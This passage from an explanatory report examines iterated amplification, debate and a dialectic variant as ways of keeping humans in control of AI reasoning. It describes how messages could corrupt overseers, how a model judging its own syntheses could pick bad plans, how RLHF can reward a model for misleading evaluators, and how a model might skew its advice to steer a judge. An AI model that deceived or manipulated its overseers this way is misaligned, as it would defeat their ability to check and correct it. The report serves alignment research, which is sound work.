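The two also disagreed about how much human labour it would take to catch a model that imitates people faithfully almost all the time. Christiano had earlier suggested training many imitators, comparing their predictions, and consulting a real person where they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that eliminating the bad imitators could take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, which is 56,000 years of work at 250 days a year. Christiano thought a small number of samples per bad imitator would probably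 be enough, but he had become pessimistic about the method anyway. He added that a scheme only ten times slower than its unsafe competitors would still almost certainly fail.

IDA is meant to keep the gap between overseer and model small by using many short steps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds in a similar chain, in which each trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one. It measures ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. In its numerical examples, oversight of a system 400 points stronger than the starting overseer succeeded less than 52% of the time, even with the best number of steps, and larger gaps lowered this further. These figures don't directly measure IDA, because the paper models oversight as a contest, while the person and the assistants in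 IDA are supposed to cooperate. But in any chain, more steps mean more chances to fail. If each step has a 95% chance of going well, ten in a row all go well only about 60% of the time.

### What could corrupt an overseer?

So far the planner has been honest but sometimes mistaken. Christiano also considers overseers who stop trying to help. He calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with the person it is talking to by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An "attack" is a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a blackmail threat or a clever argument that the overseer ought to sabotage the project.

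Christiano distinguishes random lapses from lapses that an argument can cause. Using himself as the example, he supposes that one day in a million he has an irresistible urge to see the world burn. A group of copies can outvote the one with the urge, because the others probably don't have it on the same day. But if a clever argument would corrupt him, it will corrupt all ten copies who read it. This is another case of shared errors, except that an adversary can cause them on purpose.

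His proposed defence is to make sure that no overseer ever reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack:

1. Measure how complex a message is by how unlikely it is to turn up when a well-meaning person picks messages at random.
2. Find a level of complexity below which no message corrupts a careful overseer.
3. Break every question into simpler ones until each piece is below that level.
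4. Build groups out of groups in the same way, so that any message able to corrupt the whole system has to be more and more complex.

Christiano suggests testing the second step by brute force. One person writing a possible attack every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. If they aim for dangerous messages, he expects them to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times more often than random sampling would, making their work equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random messages. He feels fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ messages containing no attack, but unsafe with a set of 10³⁰. He doesn't know where the first attacks would appear between those sizes.

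The third step needs subquestions that reveal little about the original question. If each question leads to 16 subquestions, Christiano's calculation requires that a reader have no more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question from any one of them. "What did tunnels cost in similar cities?" could come from hundreds of different questions, so it probably qualifies. "Are the tunnels in the first design worth their cost to this city?" reveals almost everything about the original question. Christiano says his definition of complexity can't be the right one, and the plan is best treated as only a sketch.

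Dai also worries that people, like trained models, may judge badly when they meet something very different from what they have experienced, even if nobody designed it to mislead them. An overseer in a large tree could encounter such things often. She may receive a fragment of an argument about ethics, or a description of a technology that doesn't exist yet, without knowing what her answer is for. She might mean well and still give answers that she would reject if she could see the whole question.

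### How much should the overseer see?

Christiano's defence depends on small messages, but his case for decomposition is easier to believe if the overseer can read and think freely. Saunders noticed that discussions of IDA often confuse these two kinds of oversight, and named them low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight.

A high-bandwidth overseer, such as the planner described so far, has between 15 minutes and a day for each task. She can read as much of the material as she has time for, take requests in ordinary language and look at whatever her assistants send back.

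A low-bandwidth overseer may see only questions and assistants' replies that belong to a limited set of messages, though she can pass other information on to other copies of herself without looking at it. Christiano gives 10⁸ and 10³⁰ as figures for the size of this set, which Saunders translates into roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse black-and-white photograph. In principle, a table with a prepared response to every message in a set that small could replace the overseer. Anyone who doubts that copies of such a table could design a transit system therefore has the same reason to doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

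High-bandwidth oversight keeps the common sense that makes a human overseer attractive. She can notice that a question is odd, use skills she can't explain, and reject a plan for a station if passengers couldn't find the station. It also seems possible to try some version of high-bandwidth oversight with existing technology. But she may read something that corrupts her, and a corrupted copy of her can pass the attack to the others. Larger trees are more exposed because they contain more copies who might read it.

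Low bandwidth makes it feasible to test what the overseer might read, but it gives up much of what she knows. Saunders summarises Dai's point as being that people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps, and the model would learn from that instead of learning to reason from humans. Christiano thinks even vision might still be possible, because he tried Irving's game, in which two players argue about a photograph down to a single pixel. Amplification could follow the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels to edges to ears to a cat, though this would be very different from recognising a cat by looking at it.

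The choice illustrates Yudkowsky's overall complaint that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but that the answers made other difficulties worse. Small messages protect the overseer but make hard questions harder to decompose. Time limits involve a similar trade-off. As Yudkowsky understood the scheme, each simulated person worked for only a day because training needs many examples, and producing one example of a month's thought takes as much effort as producing about thirty examples of a day's thought. He could not find a combination of these choices that he expected to work.

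Saunders drew the more limited conclusion that people who are reassured because high-bandwidth oversight seems natural should not also rely on Christiano's confidence in IDA, since Christiano thought low bandwidth was the more promising way to make it secure. Writing the post made Saunders more nervous about IDA. He still thought high-bandwidth oversight was worth studying, partly because it could be used for a limited time on limited tasks, and partly because if people can't decompose problems with plenty of context, they won't be able to with only ten words.

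### Why good intentions are not enough

Yudkowsky argued that the whole system could still do harm even if its overseers were uncorrupted and all wanted to help, because people can apply their values only to things they understand. He called Christiano's tree of short-lived helpers a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who speaks no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written rules. The system can handle Chinese even though the man doesn't understand it, and by the same reasoning, his kindness wouldn't make its replies kind.

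Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He argued that harmful behaviour results from specific pressures in a system, such as a search for whatever scores highest on a flawed measure. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them without introducing any. This is a better argument than the one Yudkowsky first attacked, but it makes the overseers' job harder, because they have to recognise the pressures.

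In Christiano's example, an overseer has to decide what to do for a user. She asks one assistant what the user values and another which action is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, so she could easily miss that together they produce a search for the action that scores highest on a rough description of someone's values, which is the process Christiano wants to avoid. If the planner's assistant described the citizens' values as short journeys, building the highest-scoring network might require demolishing a neighbourhood to save them four minutes.

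Christiano concludes that "being sensible" is not enough for the human operator. Saunders illustrates what more could be required by imagining three kinds of overseer. The first is a worker hired online who gets a few minutes to split up a question. The second is a table in which a safety research team has written down 100 million possible questions, the subquestions for each, and simple code for combining the answers. The third falls between these two and is a worker who has studied the team's manual on breaking questions down safely, and whose work the team monitors. Saunders thinks the case for trusting HCH is incomplete if it rests on the hired worker's good sense, because that leaves out the team's preparation.

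For the transit question, the manual might tell the planner to ask which plans the residents would object to and why, and never to ask for the best plan according to a list of values. The worker can also handle small surprises that a table would miss, such as a typing error in the question. But the more the manual has to specify, the more the scheme depends on researchers foreseeing every way reasoning can go wrong, and one of IDA's attractions was that it seemed to avoid this. Nobody appears to have written such a manual and tested it on a large tree of people.

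Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano agreed that nearly all the difficulties were real, but replied that most of them also face every other approach to alignment. Even if he is right, that is a reason to keep working on the difficulties and doesn't make a system built before they are solved any more trustworthy.

### What have experiments with people shown?

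The research organisation Ought set out to test the key assumption through experiments on "factored cognition", the idea that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it into pieces that others solve separately, with little time or context. In 2018, Saunders treated these experiments as the way to find out whether high-bandwidth oversight could solve difficult problems. A later forum question, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, states that Ought's attempts failed and that this made many people pessimistic. It cites no results and received no replies, so it is better evidence of the pessimism than of the failure. Its author adds, reasonably, that Ought emphasised pieces that people could finish quickly, which IDA doesn't strictly require.

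Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to whole books in 2021. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until a single summary covered the book. People could compare each summary with the text it was based on, without reading the book first. A fixed rule divided the text, so the study did not test whether people can find good subquestions. Books also suit decomposition unusually well because their passages come in order, but a detail that matters only in the last chapter may still be missing from the summary of the first.

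The most informative recent test gives the person a different role. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. In one condition, Gemini divided each question into subtasks and answered each subtask several times. If its answers to a subtask mostly agreed, the person saw a suggested answer she could edit. She answered the remaining subtasks herself. Gemini then either split the unresolved subtasks further or combined the answers for her to review.

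Three-person panels, whose answer was their members' most common response, were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with the subtasks. The rise was small because two larger changes partly offset each other. The panels' accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini, answering separately, got right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong. That amounts to roughly 290 more correct answers in the first group and roughly 210 fewer in the second.

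This is a bad sign for amplification, because the overseer's corrections are what would make the next model better, and she teaches the model nothing new by agreeing with it when it is right. In practice, panels judged fewer of the detailed unsafe plans correctly with the subtasks (84.9%) than without help (89.7%).

People often had little left to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and it left none blank in 86.5% of the sessions. Its confidence was measured by how often its own answers agreed, so a mistake it made every time would look like a safe suggestion. The researchers caution that they did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect. On two sets of questions, the assistant had no web search, while the version of Gemini used for comparison did. In IDA, the planner would choose the subquestions herself,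 which might keep her more alert or might just take her longer.

Other recent work requires less of the person. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that divides a complex task into a tree of small choices. Users select or rank options, and the system applies their preferences to later choices, so someone who couldn't write a full specification can still guide the result. The planner could say that she prefers frequent trains to fast ones without knowing how to write a timetable. This helps her express what she wants, but it helps her much less to find out whether the finished design contains an error, because the system selects the choices she sees.

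For tasks that are hard to decompose, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision among experts rather than dividing the task. Each expert only has to rule out wrong answers in her own field. If a transit delay has four possible causes, a signalling engineer who rules out the signals still leaves three, but many such judgements can together train or test a model. This would let the engineer who can spot overcrowded platforms apply that skill to the whole drawing. The method needs a list of possible answers for the experts to rule out, which the planner's hardest questions rarely have.

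## Can a dialectic step serve inside iterated amplification?

A model that argues against its own advice could help an overseer who forgets to ask about construction work or accepts a cost estimate because it looks detailed. Two claims from May 2018 bear on whether IDA could include one. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate and amplification are roughly equivalent, and that they had found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Worley responded that a dialectic approach would be similar too, but would remove the contest from debate and replace amplification and distillation with the cycle of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. He gave this idea one sentence and does not seem to have developed it.

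### One question tree, two ways to use it

Debate and amplification can work on the same tree of questions. Christiano and colleagues drew up part of one for the transit decision. The choice between the two designs is at the top, with their usefulness, total cost and risks below it. Total cost divides into costs such as disruption, construction and maintenance. To estimate construction costs, someone has to find comparable projects and work out how this one differs from them.

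Amplification answers every question in the tree, while a debate follows only the path in dispute. Under amplification, the planner needs answers on usefulness, cost and risk before she can decide, and each of those depends on the answers below it. In a debate, suppose Alice recommends the first design and Bob disputes her figure for total cost. Alice breaks the figure into its parts. Bob disputes the construction cost, then her claim that the project resembles earlier ones. The judge looks at the drawings, sees the tunnels and rules for Bob. If Alice had been right on every point Bob disputed, the judge would have accepted the rest of the tree without checking it, assuming that Bob would have attacked its weakest part.

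Irving and colleagues make the comparison with debate precise by splitting amplification into three modules. The Answerer answers questions, the Questioner breaks a question into subquestions, and the Checker combines the subanswers into a final answer. The Answerer corresponds to one debater, the Questioner to the other, and the Checker to the judge. But the Questioner learns to ask what a person would ask, while a debater learns to say whatever exposes its opponent's errors. Designers can narrow this difference by rewarding the Questioner for revealing inconsistencies in the Answerer's responses, or by training debaters on statements that people wrote. In complexity theory, debate corresponds to a definition of PSPACE based on games of limited length, and amplification to one based on recursion of limited depth. Christiano has written that he and Irving expect either both methods to work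 or neither.

Debate and amplification are still not interchangeable. If a judge who can compare two options at a time has to choose among 1,024 holiday destinations, a debate needs only two statements, but amplification needs ten levels of pairwise comparisons. Irving and colleagues attribute the difference to the opposing debater's ability to pick out one objection among many, which a human questioner may lack. They add that the difference disappears if the questioner is trained as an adversary. Christiano and colleagues note that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in a debate the answers come from a debater who is defending a position on the main question.

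### A cycle that never divides its question

Worley's cycle has neither an opponent who picks the path nor an overseer who covers the branches, so the equivalence does not automatically extend to it. He did not analyse its complexity, but the earlier results suggest that if one untrusted model writes the thesis, the arguments on both sides and the synthesis, and the judge only reads them, the judge can settle only questions whose answers have a short proof (the class NP). The whole cycle then amounts to one long message from one persuader, even though it presents both sides. A judge who could trust the model would be in a better position, but the protocol can't assume that trust because it is supposed to establish it.

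The shape of the cycle matters even with an honest model. If an overseer asks her assistants several questions, and they do the same with assistants of their own, the questions form a tree, whereas asking one assistant one question at each step forms a chain. Five dialectic cycles also form a chain, because each synthesis becomes the next thesis.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger proves that HCH can solve any problem in PSPACE even when each person asks only one question, forming a chain. Each person carries out one step of a computation and writes down its complete state for the next person. The chain may have to be enormous. A computation with only 20 bits of working memory can pass through about a million states, so it might need a million people. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, reaches a class that is probably larger, using a strategy in which one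 answer can draw on several others.

Long chains of questions take many rounds of training in IDA, because each successful round adds roughly one level. To add up 1,024 numbers with a chain, each person asks for the sum of all but the last number and then adds that number. The model would need about a thousand rounds to learn the full sum. It would need only about ten with a tree, in which each person asks for the sums of the two halves and adds them.

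But even the slow chain makes progress, because each question is one number shorter than the one before. The dialectic cycle doesn't require its questions to get smaller. "Which design should the city build?" is as hard in the fifth cycle as in the first, and the planner still doesn't know what the tunnels cost. One of the statements might mention the tunnels, but Worley's steps don't require anyone to investigate the tunnels separately. A designer could add that requirement by making the antithesis include a smaller question on which the thesis depends, and sending that question to a fresh copy of the model. The cycle would then branch, and would in effect be a way of choosing subquestions for amplification.

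### Three possible designs

Nobody appears to have published a design that combines Worley's cycle with IDA. The three designs compared here are original to this report. They are based on his sketch and the published IDA procedure, and their figures are made up for illustration.

| Design | Who judges | What the new model learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cycle replaces amplification | An outside judge at first, later the model | The synthesis, which becomes the next round's thesis | No person shapes the answers any more |
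| The cycle helps with each subquestion | The planner, or a model that imitates her | Her final answer | She reads far more and may still see only weak objections |
| The model learns to give the final synthesis directly | Whoever approved the training examples | The last synthesis of a long exchange | It copies the look of a balanced answer |

Dialectic could replace the amplification step. In each round, the model would argue with itself and a new model would learn to reproduce the synthesis. This works only if the syntheses are better than the answers the model would have given directly. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the model's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong, and that the new model copies the results perfectly. A model that starts at 50% accuracy reaches 57.5% after one round, 63% after two and 78% after ten. It cannot pass 80%, because at that level each round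 spoils as many answers as it corrects (four in every hundred). A model that starts at 90% falls towards 80%.

If each cycle corrects a fraction f of wrong answers and makes a fraction b of right ones wrong, accuracy settles at f/(f + b). Both rates might improve as the model does, but the cycle doesn't ensure this. There is better reason to expect improvement from amplification, because it gives the model easier questions, which the model is more likely to get right.

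Christiano and colleagues compare IDA to expert iteration, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a slow search finds better moves and a network learns to play them immediately. The rules of Go determine who won, so the search has an outside standard. In IDA the planner supplies the standard, and if self-argument takes her place, the model has only its own view of how much risk the city should accept. Replacing her this way therefore makes most sense where a program can check the answers, but that is where people least need scalable oversight.

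**Helping with each subquestion.** Here the planner's role doesn't change. She asks an assistant what the tunnels will cost, and it returns an estimate, the cases for and against it, and a revised estimate. She reads these and decides what to use. The new model learns from her final answer to the main question, as in ordinary IDA.

The antithesis could help most by revealing her own mistakes. An objection such as "none of these projects closed a main road for two years" would remind her that she never asked about disruption. She could then put that question to another copy that had not seen the exchange and so had no position to defend. This is close to the adversarial Questioner that Irving and colleagues suggested. A designer would probably need to reward the model for objections that turn out to matter, since a lone model would not otherwise be rewarded for exposing its own errors.

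This help gives the planner more to read. With three statements a side and one synthesis, each cycle adds seven passages. Over 10,000 training questions with three subquestions each, that makes 210,000 passages, which would take her 3,500 hours to read at a minute each. She could run the cycle only when two copies of the model disagree, but then she would get no help with errors they share. H′, the model that imitates her, would have to learn how she responds to arguments as well as to plain answers, and would need new examples whenever the assistants started arguing differently.

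A developer could run five cycles on many questions, have a judge approve the results, and train a model on only the questions and final syntheses. The model would then give users an answer immediately. IDA also discards its intermediate work, and Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model may solve a task quite differently from the person who broke it down. They count this as an advantage because solving the parts of a problem separately can be inefficient.

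The loss is more serious for dialectic, because its purpose is to raise objections. If most syntheses lie between the thesis and the antithesis, the model may learn to give moderate answers without considering any objection. A planner who receives a figure of 130 million can't tell whether the model considered the tunnels. Training the model to give the strongest remaining objection to its answer would preserve some of the benefit, provided someone checked the objections too.

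Training directly on the result of five cycles also removes the chances to catch mistakes along the way. Christiano and colleagues perform only one step of decomposition in each iteration. A developer who similarly trained on one cycle at a time would need five rounds of training, but a person could inspect the model after each one.

### What does each method leave unchecked?

If a question is split in two, and each part is split again down to a depth of ten, the tree ends in 1,024 simple questions. A debate needs ten steps to reach one of them. Five dialectic cycles with three statements per side contain 30 statements and five syntheses, regardless of the tree's size.

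| Method | What someone examines | What nobody examines |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | All 1,024 simple questions | Whether these were the right questions |
| Debate | One path of ten steps | The other 1,023 simple questions |
| Five dialectic cycles | 30 statements that the model chose | At least 994 simple questions |

In a full tree, people also have to combine answers at 1,023 points, and a missing question can make the result wrong even if every answer is correct. Debate leaves more of the tree unexamined than dialectic does, but an opponent who knows where the error is has a reason to direct the debate to it.

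The 30 statements are much weaker evidence than their number suggests. If each addressed a different simple question chosen at random, the chance of covering a single faulty question would be 2.9%. Only half of the statements argue against the thesis, so the chance that an objection addresses the fault is about 1.5%. An honest model that knows about the fault would mention it at once, making most of the 30 statements unnecessary. If the model doesn't know, a few dozen more statements won't help much.

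The cycles also become harder to judge as they go on. If every synthesis has to take account of all the statements so far, that means six statements for the first synthesis and 30 for the fifth. Someone who rereads everything before assessing each synthesis will read 90 statements over the five cycles, counting repeats.

Amplification takes less work in training than these counts suggest. One training example takes two subanswers and one combination, compared with ten steps and a verdict for the debate and 35 passages for the five cycles. The tradeoff is that IDA needs about ten successful rounds, each built on the last.

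A developer also can't always fall back on writing out the full tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short enough for a model to carry out even when the version a person could judge is far too long to produce. Debate explores only a small part of the long version, which makes it vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Amplification has a similar weakness when the planner's breakdown includes questions the model can't answer. The planner may not be able to tell a bad breakdown from a good one without opening every branch. A dialectic step could record a suspicion that something is wrong, but it wouldn't show her which branch to open.

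### When the model becomes its own judge

In the final stage of Worley's sketch, the model assesses its own statements and syntheses. Inside IDA, this would remove the human check that the scheme depends on. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about human-moderated debates, describes the aim as tracing every answer we rely on back to something a person fully understood. A model that approves its own synthesis can break that connection at any point without anyone seeing where.

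The best reply is that a model trained on thousands of examples of what the planner accepts and rejects could apply her standards when she is absent. IDA already depends on something similar, because H′ imitates her on most training questions. Irving and colleagues likewise propose a model that predicts the judge's verdicts, since human time is expensive. They argue that this model doesn't have to be as capable as the debaters, and that researchers can test it by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

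In both cases, however, people keep supplying new verdicts. In Worley's last stage, the model would have only verdicts on arguments it no longer makes. The judge would also change, because the training that improves the syntheses alters the same network that assesses them. Using a frozen copy as the judge would prevent this, but the copy would become increasingly outdated.

A model that agrees with the planner on nearly all syntheses can still choose bad plans most of the time. Suppose its verdict matches hers on 98% of syntheses, and the other 2% are bad plans to which it gives its highest score. If it writes 100 independent syntheses and keeps the one it rates best, it will choose a bad plan 87% of the time. A random sample of ordinary syntheses would show only about 2% disagreement, which might look like an excellent result.

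The human verdicts may already be wrong, since RLHF can reward a model for misleading its evaluators, as the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes. A model that learns from such verdicts will repeat their mistakes even when there are no longer any humans in the process who might notice them.

Regular human checks would limit the damage. They should cover the syntheses the model rates most highly and a random selection of the others. But on the hardest questions the planner's unaided verdict may be worth little, so a dialectic scheme for these questions probably has to keep both the planner and her assistants.

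### Hubinger's combination of amplification and debate

Hubinger worked out a scheme that keeps them in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020). He was looking for a reinforcement learning objective that could help to train an amplification model, and saw that debate already provides one in the form of a winner and a loser. His debaters are copies of the amplified system, meaning a person with access to the model. The procedure runs as follows:

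1. The system draws a question.
2. The amplified system writes an argument, which includes the answer it would give. The record shows how it arrived at the argument, in enough detail for researchers to inspect the model's internal workings.
3. The amplified system decides whether this argument is a sufficient answer. If not, it writes another.
4. When the exchange ends, the amplified system decides whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
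5. The model learns from three signals: a reward for winning the debate, a penalty for potentially catastrophic behaviour, and a measure of how far its direct answers differ from those of the amplified system.

To save effort, the procedure sometimes lets the model answer alone in place of the amplified system.

If the first argument is always sufficient, no debate takes place and the model imitates the person and her assistants, as in ordinary IDA. Longer exchanges make the procedure more like debate. Developers can also shift the balance by changing the weight of the debate reward. If they gradually reduce that weight to zero, training ends as pure imitation. Hubinger thought the scheme might get the benefits of both, including arguments that people would not have thought of. He was much less sure that the trained model would pursue the intended objective, and thought this would depend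 on the tools available for inspecting it.

A commenter objected that the case for debate assumes two players who each try to win, whereas here the arguments pass through people who aren't playing that way. Suppose you advise someone at rock-paper-scissors who plays rock a third of the time when you recommend paper. To make her play each move equally often, you have to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. A model could likewise learn to give the planner skewed advice to compensate for the way she would misuse good advice. Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the process to end as amplification, so a different debate equilibrium did not worry him much. That is reasonable if the debate reward fades, but habits learned earlier might not fade with it.

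Another commenter doubted that the odd and even turns would oppose each other. If one answer is likely to convince the judge, the model may learn to give it on every turn. This would be a defect in a debate, but it is close to what Worley wanted, because a speaker could adopt the better answer as soon as it appeared.

A dialectic version could keep most of the procedure. The planner and her assistants would write a thesis, the case against it and a synthesis, then decide whether the synthesis needed another cycle. The model would learn to give the syntheses she accepted. If the thesis was good enough, she could stop there, and the scheme would reduce to ordinary amplification. Nobody has tested this version, and apparently nobody has proposed it.

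The designer would still have to decide whether to reward the arguments. Rewarding the two sides separately would bring back debate, along with its pressure to exploit the judge. With imitation alone, the model would gain nothing by persuading her, and the antithesis would serve only to help her think. Irving said in his 2019 talk that pure imitation keeps amplification closer to the human but may not be enough. For a first experiment, imitation seems the better choice, because any improvement would then come from the dialectic step rather than from debate.
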